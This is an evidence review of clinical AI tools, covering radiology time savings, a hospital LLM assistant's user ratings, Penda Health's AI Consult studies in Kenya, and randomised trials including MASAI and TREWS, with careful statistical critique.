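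In liver CT, the time AI saved depended on the task. It saved eight seconds when radiologists had to list every lesion, and one second when they listed only those that might be cancer. A hospital that uses the shorter list would save little time. In breast ultrasound, some readers became much faster and two did not speed up. Results for prostate MRI vary even more, according to *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*. Reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study, and rose from about four minutes to more than four and a half in another.

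In all these tests, doctors had only one task and did not have to answer the phone or explain a result to a colleague. Most of the tests used past cases that were ready to read.

### Time in live care

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed only studies of AI in real clinical work. Searches up to May 2023 found 48 studies, 33 of which measured time. Of those, 22 reported that tasks took less time with AI, and the reduction was statistically significant in 13. Eight studies found no saving, and in three the researchers had clinicians consult the AI after a normal reading, which could only add time.

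The two-thirds figure gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one, so the reviewers pooled the results of similar studies. The table shows the difference in time, measured in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that work was faster with AI.

| Task | Studies pooled | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading CT scans | 4 | −0.60 (−2.02 to 0.82) |
| Colonoscopy, whole procedure | 5 | −0.04 (−0.76 to 0.67) |
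| Time to a finished report, scans flagged for bleeding in the head | 3 | 0.03 (−0.50 to 0.56) |

None of the three analyses confirmed a time saving, but they don't rule one out, because the intervals are wide and results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. For CT scans, the data are consistent with either a large saving or a substantial delay.

The individual studies were also weak. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious or critical in 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies and as high in all three randomised ones. Seventeen studies did not explain how they obtained their times. Twenty-five of the 48 had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Hospitals that saw no benefit may also never have published their results.

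*Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reports a similar count: efficiency improved in 22 of 31 studies, did not change in seven and worsened in two. The two reviews probably share many studies. *Radiologist burnout* also finds that the evidence does not conclusively show a gain in efficiency, but it relies on Wenderott and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

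### Why the savings shrink

One reason AI may not save time is that clinicians also have to read its output. In two older studies in the review, radiologists examined the computer's findings after their own reading. This added 23 seconds to a reading of about two minutes in one study and 22 seconds to a reading of 75 seconds in the other. Among the 37 studies that described how AI changed the work, 13 used it as a second reader, and only two let it remove cases from the clinicians' list. AI can reduce the reading workload in breast screening, but if a person still has to check every scan, a second reader saves time only by making each reading faster.

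One US study in the review used AI to flag scans with suspected bleeding in the head and move them up the radiologists' list. The median wait for flagged scans fell from 15 minutes 45 seconds to 12 minutes 1 second. The median time to read them rose from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes 14 seconds, though this could be due to chance. Patients with a bleed probably got their results sooner, but the AI did not reduce the radiologists' work.

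The benefit of reordering also depends on the type of patient. In another US study, the average wait for flagged outpatient scans fell from over 11 hours to 70 minutes. For flagged emergency scans, it fell only from 85 to 72 minutes, a difference that chance could explain. Staff were presumably already reading emergency scans early. If the total amount of reading stays the same, some patients whose scans the AI did not flag must wait longer.

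Time savings can also be too small for staff to notice. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds, with the gain confined to normal images. At that rate, a radiologist saves two and a half minutes per 100 X-rays.

By contrast, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that in real-world reporting, the median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds when AI drafted it, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Nearly all the unaided medians are exactly 2 minutes, which suggests that the system recorded those times in whole minutes, but rounding could not explain a drop this large.

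The results probably differ because the software took over the writing instead of adding something to read. Twelve seconds is close to the time radiologists in the larger X-ray study needed just to look at an image, so a quick sign-off isn't necessarily careless. To find out, a hospital would have to count the errors that radiologists left in the drafts.

Studies in real care have rarely measured cognitive workload. Wenderott and colleagues found none on AI imaging that assessed it separately from time or the number of scans. Their review therefore has no result to compare with AICare's lower NASA-TLX score, and a tool that feels undemanding in a quiet office may not feel that way on a busy ward.

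### Ratings from routine use

Feedback buttons avoid the artificial setting because clinicians rate a tool while using it for their own patients, but few people press them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model assistant inside Stanford's electronic health record. Users could ask it about a patient and then click thumbs up or thumbs down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 (1.6%) of 74,729 logged interactions. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and the hospital's own safety tests, the researchers had 878 rated queries. Users had given a thumbs down to a third of those answers.

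The team then tried to predict rejections before the assistant answered. They trained a simple statistical model on the early ratings, tested it on the following 19 weeks and retrained it each week. The table shows how well the model ranked queries by risk of rejection with different inputs.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the query | 0.618 |
| Department | 0.661 |
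| Department, user's role and language model used | 0.715 |
| All of these, with the text | 0.719 |

Adding the department, the role and the language model used to the text made predictions of rejection considerably better, but the text added almost nothing once those three were included. In the rated data, information about the user was more useful than the content of their question. GPT-4.1, given the same kinds of information, predicted rejection barely better than chance.

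Unell and colleagues suggest that people in different jobs expect different things. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the heart failure emergency that had brought the patient to hospital. A nurse practitioner who wants an overview before a clinic visit might accept a less detailed summary. But the published results count answers, not people, so a few frequent raters could have produced much of the pattern. With 878 ratings spread across 129 departments, the model may partly have learned individual raters' habits.

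The voluntary ratings cannot show how often users as a whole were dissatisfied. Residents used the assistant a lot but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it far more often. People may also be more likely to rate an answer that annoys them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are poor, and that users rate 5% of the poor answers and 1% of the good ones. That gives five thumbs down and nine thumbs up, so about 36% of the ratings would be negative although only 10% of the answers were poor. The ratings could also understate dissatisfaction if disappointed users leave without rating the answer.

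A thumbs up does not prove that an answer was correct. Users may approve an answer without noticing an invented fact in it, or reject a correct one for being too long when they are in a hurry.

A hospital could still use the predictions to decide when the assistant should show a warning or decline to answer, but it would have to accept many mistakes. At a strict threshold, the model flagged 25 queries, 22 of which ended in rejection, but it missed another 146 rejections. At a loose threshold, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that users accepted. Warnings on nearly every answer would soon cause the alert fatigue seen with older tools.

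Ratings become less reliable as evidence once a hospital starts tuning the assistant to improve them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, make this argument about AI judges, models that grade another model's output. In one study they cite, a change of instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend comparing the new and old versions on cases not used in the tuning, with assessors who don't know which version they are grading. The same test would suit an assistant whose developers had rewritten its instructions to get fewer thumbs down.

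## How AI Consult was redesigned and tested in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which are open 24 hours a day and together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to comment on a visit as it happens, and in January 2025 it released a redesigned version to replace it. Researchers studied how staff used the first version, then tested the second in two studies that randomly assigned which clinicians had it.

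Penda had already tried a simpler, rule-based tool in 2019–2020, which gave reminders for some common conditions (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%, helped by other quality-improvement work at the same time. But the rules covered few conditions, whereas a language model can comment on any visit.

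### Version 1: advice on request

In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice by clicking a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing a type of feedback, such as a one-paragraph summary or a full review of the case. The system sent the visit's data, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the answer as text.

Korom and colleagues put AI Consult's use at about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the system's logs for 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024 and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits, averaging 21.7%. The 60% may refer to later months or to a narrower set of visits.

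The same researchers spoke to 42 staff members. Clinicians sometimes skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so mistakes they were confident about could go unchecked. Staff also complained about unreliable internet connections and unsuitable advice, such as recommendations for drugs that were not available in Kenya. One clinician said the tool could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Most requests (61%) were for the short summary, and 15% were for the full review.

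In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which a clinician had requested the full review. In 62% of them, the clinician made no changes in response. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model had offered helpful guidance. These problems did not show up in the clinicians' feedback. They rated 31% of the tool's answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs up.

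The physicians also judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). The final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of them (58%). Where the clinician's first notes contained a risk and the model could have helped, the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 22% of visits. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

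That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who then left the notes unchanged would appear to have adopted the model's bad advice. The clinician would have missed a chance to correct the mistake, but the model would not have caused it.

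Penda's quality team had found no unsafe advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably had different standards for harm or saw different kinds of cases.

### Version 2: checks in the background

The redesigned tool does not wait for a request. It works in four steps:

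1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines.
2. When the clinician moves to another field, the system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The clinician can keep working in the meantime.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. If the clinician changes the entry, the check runs again and the colour may change.

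| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Clinicians who acknowledge a red alert do not have to follow it. The three colours reduce the risk of alert fatigue by limiting interruptions to the most important problems.

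Choosing when to run the check took several attempts. Penda first considered running it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Running the check as soon as the clinician left a field gave advice while the decision was still easy to change.

The new trigger also caused a fault. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The system then checked the unfinished notes and could produce another red alert. Testers got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups that made no clinical sense. Engineers fixed this by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

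Testing also led to the green tick. An early version showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Penda set the threshold for each colour by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples. There was no numerical cut-off to adjust, so the instructions had to describe which gaps were serious. Penda used missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, as an example of a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but recording them all would have required too great a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda made the standard more lenient.

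Penda preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models because advice had to arrive in time for the clinician to use it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on difficult health questions but take longer.

In the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the tool was still too slow. Response times had risen sharply when many clinicians used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in tests before launch. After engineers rewrote the code, the average response took less than three seconds.

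Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so even a fast alert came too late. Penda adapted its workflow to the tool by coaching them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave version 2 to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, chosen at random within each clinic, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. After some clinicians had left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the model ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

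Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the results. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the scope for bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

The 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

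| Part of the visit | First month | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, in the second period, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. Errors were still common among clinicians who had the tool.

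Korom and colleagues attribute the larger effect from March to the active rollout that began then. During the first month, Penda had noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. In 35–40% of visits, the model's last output on at least one part of the visit was red, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with a final red output fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

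The coaching probably helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. Engineers had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions, and clinicians had more practice with it. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller in the second period. Clinicians without AI Consult did not receive the same coaching, so the results for March and April reflect the tool and the coaching together.

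Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the model's first output was red for at least one part fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among clinicians without the tool, it stayed between 45% and 50%, so a change in the model's instructions cannot explain the fall. Clinicians with the tool may have become better at treating patients, or better at writing notes that avoided red outputs.

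The ratings have a similar weakness, because the physicians judged only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions as a colleague but recorded more of the answers would have scored better. This could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors, though it is less likely to explain better choices of medicine.

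The model's colours partly matched the physicians' judgement of treatment, but not of tests. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment output was red, and in 34% where it was green. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. A green output was therefore only moderately reassuring about treatment, and gave no useful information about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests.

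Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the model ran many checks. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, but another 21 who had the tool did not respond. Some respondents complained of too many alerts. One said the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

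Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

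Penda reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In one case, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the group without the tool. The model had flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination, but its alerts were hidden from clinicians in that group.

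### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a trial began at all 16 clinics to test whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to use the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the study. Penda staff were among the authors, and two of them held stock options in the company.

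The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. At least two members of an independent panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

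Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But Agweyu and colleagues explain that clinicians could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the model's text rather than a change in care. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons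 involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

Antibiotics cost about $0.15 less per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. This result may differ from the first study's partly because of how the researchers measured time and which visits they included. Clinicians in the trial also had no extra incentive to act on the alerts, and ignoring an alert takes less time than dealing with it.

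The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts in detail and rated the advice in 918 of them (about 92%) as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so most of these interruptions had a good reason. This percentage differs from the positive predictive value of a sepsis alert, because advice can be sound even if the patient would have recovered without it.

| What the clinician did after a red alert | Alerts | Share |
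|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 23.2% |

The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians completely rejected only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of these cases they had followed the advice in full or in part. In many cases, clinicians apparently acted on one point but not another, which a simple count of accepted and rejected alerts would not show.

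NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, did act on an alert. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says it is seldom wrong. This single case doesn't establish how often the tool helps.

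### Why the crude and adjusted results differ

The raw percentages slightly favour the clinicians without AI Consult, while the adjusted odds ratio favours those with it. This can happen when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics with different failure rates. The table shows an invented example.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
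| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure was more common. An adjusted analysis largely removes this distortion by allowing each clinic its own failure rate.

The real groups were also split unevenly across clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it. Zimmerman contributed 401 and 1,088, and Kawangware 24 and 329. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The uneven split probably caused the reversal, but this is not certain because the paper does not list failures by clinic. A few busy clinicians with unusually high failure rates could have had a similar effect, because the crude percentages count every patient equally.

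The adjusted result is the better estimate because the trial randomised clinicians, not individual patients. It is still imprecise because there were only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two each on average, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from ordinary differences between clinicians.

NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures in the trial that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. A reader who saw only one of these reports could be misled about which group had more failures.

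### What the trial could not detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could still matter. If the estimate were correct and applied to all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year.

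Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that confirming an effect of this size would take a much larger trial, of about 139,000 people. This is partly because many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Hospitalisation and death were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, so the trial could not rule out rare harms. The 14-day follow-up would also miss most of the benefit of diagnosing a long-term condition such as high blood pressure.

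Some features of the trial could have hidden part of the tool's effect. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it in the first study, and would have kept anything it had taught them about avoiding common mistakes. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than at other clinics.

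The trial also tested the tool without the extra encouragement to use it that Korom and colleagues consider essential. If they are right, a trial with coaching might find a larger effect, but would also have to count the cost of the coaching. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but most of the red alerts were already sound, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them.

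## What trials show about care and patient outcomes

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians with the tool wrote better-rated notes, but it remained unclear whether fewer treatments failed. Other trials have ended in a similar way, partly because a trial can report three kinds of result. For a sepsis alert, these would be:

- a changed decision, such as a doctor ordering antibiotics that she would otherwise have ordered later or not at all
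- a changed process of care, such as patients across the ward receiving antibiotics sooner
- a changed patient outcome, such as fewer deaths

Faster treatment may save no lives if doctors give it mainly to patients who would have recovered anyway. A trial that measured only the time to the first antibiotic would not detect this.

### What counts as a positive trial

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 54 randomised trials of AI in real care in a search up to January 2026. They classed 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. The table compares the number of positive trials given in the review's text with a count from its list of trials.

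| Type of AI | Trials | Positive (text) | Positive (list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads images or signals | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Predicts or recommends | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Chatbots and adaptive apps, mostly for patients | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 54 | 40 | 39 |

The three categories in the text add up to 42 positive trials, not 40. The text gives 16 results for the 15 trials of tools that predict or recommend. Using the count from the list lowers the positive share for these tools from 73% to 60%, so their results look more mixed than they do in the text.

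Which trials are included affects the total more than these errors do. Chatbots that help people stop smoking or manage pain had the highest share of positive results, but they do not advise clinicians. Without that category, 21 of 32 trials (66%) were positive.

The nine positive trials of tools that predict or recommend also differed greatly. One involved teaching surgical skills to medical students. In another, resident physicians interviewed simulated patients, although the review's own rules excluded simulated consultations. In a third, the time therapists took to submit their notes fell from 69 hours to 14. Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that several positive results in the review concern intermediate measures rather than patients' health.

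Only one of the nine trials had death as its main outcome. It tested decision support for 6,848 emergency patients with pneumonia in the United States, and the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias.

### Who received the output and what it asked for

The table compares six trials. The first three showed no clear benefit for patients or for clinicians' predictions, and the other three showed changes in care or outcomes.

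| Trial | Who received the output, and when | Action requested | Result with the tool, compared with none or usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnoses | Clinicians, while using the patient's record | Add the diagnosis to the record | Added in 22.1% of cases, compared with 2.3% |
| HPV vaccination | Patients and clinicians, on paper at a visit | Discuss the vaccine | 2.3% completed the course, compared with 2.2% |
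| Surgical risk | Anaesthesia clinicians reviewing operations remotely | Estimate the risk of complications | AUROC for death 0.79, compared with 0.78 |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG), risk of death | Hospital physicians, after an ECG | Reassess a high-risk patient | 3.6% died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% |
| ECG, weak heart | Primary care clinicians, by email after an ECG | Consider a heart ultrasound | 2.1% newly diagnosed, compared with 1.6% |
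| Serious-illness conversations | Cancer clinicians, before and on the day of a visit | Talk with the patient about goals and wishes | Conversations recorded at 13.5%, compared with 3.4% |

### Prompts that did not clearly help patients

A diagnosis missing from a patient's record matters partly because other software uses recorded diagnoses, for example to remind a doctor about a cholesterol test. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that infer 12 heart, lung and blood conditions from test results, medicines and billing codes. In their study, *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, four US health systems randomly assigned whether clinicians saw the resulting prompts.

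Clinicians who saw a prompt added the diagnosis in 63,777 of 288,832 cases. More than half of these additions were for hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fat in the blood). For the other 11 conditions together, clinicians accepted about 15% of prompts.

The fuller records did not produce measurably better care. At one health system, the researchers compared measures such as blood pressure control and prescriptions for cholesterol medicines, and found no clear difference in any of them after allowing for the number of comparisons. For example, cholesterol was under control in 25.9% of patients with hyperlipidaemia whose clinicians saw the prompts and 26.0% of those whose clinicians did not. One possible reason is that clinicians also ignored many of the later reminders that a recorded diagnosis triggers.

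Ceccarelli and colleagues class this trial as positive because its main aim was to complete the records, but they also use it as an example of alerts failing to improve care. Both descriptions are fair because they refer to different results. They also write that clinicians accepted 22–30% of passive alerts. The 22% figure matches the trial by Wright and colleagues, but the only 30% in that paper is a target that one health system set afterwards for alerts that interrupt clinicians. No trial listed in the review reports a 30% acceptance rate.

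The HPV vaccination trial covered 5,054 adults aged 18 to 26 at 34 primary care clinics in the US Midwest. When a patient was due for a dose, clinic staff were supposed to print one handout for the patient and another for the clinician. Staff printed them for only 44% of eligible patients in one group of clinics and 58% in a second group, which also gave patients information about the vaccine. In the second group, 1.6% of patients completed the vaccine course, compared with 2.2% in the usual-care clinics, a difference that chance could explain.

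The usual-care clinics already had an electronic reminder for clinicians, so the trial compared a new prompt with an old one. The full course is three doses over about six months, and a handout at one visit cannot guarantee that patients complete it. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, far more than a prompt was likely to achieve when so few patients finished the course. A small benefit is still possible, since 13.1% of patients in the first group received at least one dose, compared with 11.2% in usual care.

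In the surgical trial, *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2024), 89 clinicians reviewed the cases of 5,071 patients and predicted death and kidney injury after surgery, with or without a machine learning model's predictions. For kidney injury, the clinicians' AUROC was 0.73 with the model and 0.69 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

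The reviewers disagree about why the model did not help more. Ceccarelli and colleagues link the result to alert fatigue, but these clinicians were assigned to estimate risks, and the model's predictions did not interrupt them. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* suggests that clinicians anchored on their own predictions. But clinicians who saw the model's output agreed with it more often than those who did not, so they did not simply ignore it. The model's predictions may also have added little to what the clinicians already knew.

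Even a clear gain in prediction would not have shown that patients received better care. The study took place within a larger trial in which a remote team used alerts, model forecasts and case reviews to advise anaesthetists during operations. This advice had no effect on the main outcomes after surgery, which were death, respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium.

### Alerts that changed care

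Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system in Taiwan that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warns physicians when the risk is high. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with the AI system, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death over time in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of that interval is just below 1, the value that would mean no effect.

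The benefit was larger among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69). This suggests that the warnings caused the benefit, because physicians received them only for these patients. A later analysis found that flagged patients received more intensive care, which is a plausible way for the warnings to have improved survival. That analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

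Another trial in the review, by Yao and colleagues (2021), tested an AI tool that checked ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The trial included 358 primary care clinicians and 22,641 of their adult patients. Clinicians with the tool received an email when it flagged a patient, and weekly reminders if they did nothing. Compared with clinicians without the tool, they ordered more heart ultrasounds for flagged patients but not for their patients as a whole, and found about five more cases per 1,000 patients. The trial did not show whether these patients lived longer or felt better.

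The serious-illness trial by Manz and colleagues (2023) involved 20,506 cancer patients. A model identified those at high risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received emails that compared their record with their colleagues' and listed high-risk patients. They also received a text reminder on the day of the appointment, which they could opt out of for a particular patient.

The adjusted odds of a recorded conversation were 2.6 times as high with these messages. The raw percentages (3.4% and 13.5%) give an odds ratio of about 4.4, which suggests that part of the rise came from other differences between the groups. Patients in the intervention group were less likely to receive cancer drugs near the end of life, but the trial found no effect on hospice enrolment, hospital deaths or end-of-life intensive care.

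### The final results of MASAI

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those the software rated as highest risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered about 106,000 women.

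| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Their number is a better test of a screening tool than the number of cancers found at screening, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. If a tool's extra detections were all cancers of this kind, it would raise the detection rate without reducing interval cancers.

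The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, so the trial met its aim. It did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up.

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings, and the trial tested whether this led to missed cancers. The imaging tools that act as an extra reader do not reduce radiologists' work in this way. The result applies to a national screening programme that already uses two readers, so the reduction would be much smaller in a country that normally uses one.

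### Why the TREWS result does not prove an effect

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, warns clinicians of possible sepsis. A clinician opens the alert in the patient's record, reviews the evidence and confirms or dismisses the diagnosis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics.

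Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than other flagged patients. Their adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of about 19%. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

All these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow or absent ones, and clinicians decided which patients got a fast response. If patients whose sepsis looks like something else are also more likely to die, confirming an alert quickly will appear to save lives even if it has no effect. The invented example below shows how this could happen among 1,000 patients.

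| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis, 10% die | 45 of 450 | 15 of 150 |
| Less obvious sepsis, 20% die | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| All patients | 65 of 550 (11.8%) | 75 of 450 (16.7%) |

Within each row, the risk of death is the same whether or not the alert was confirmed quickly. But overall, patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly have a death rate about five percentage points lower, because more of them had obvious sepsis.

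Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how ill patients were, which would remove some of this distortion. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which may not show how ill a patient looked or how busy the ward was. A well-staffed team might both confirm alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. If clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients, the study could instead understate the benefit.

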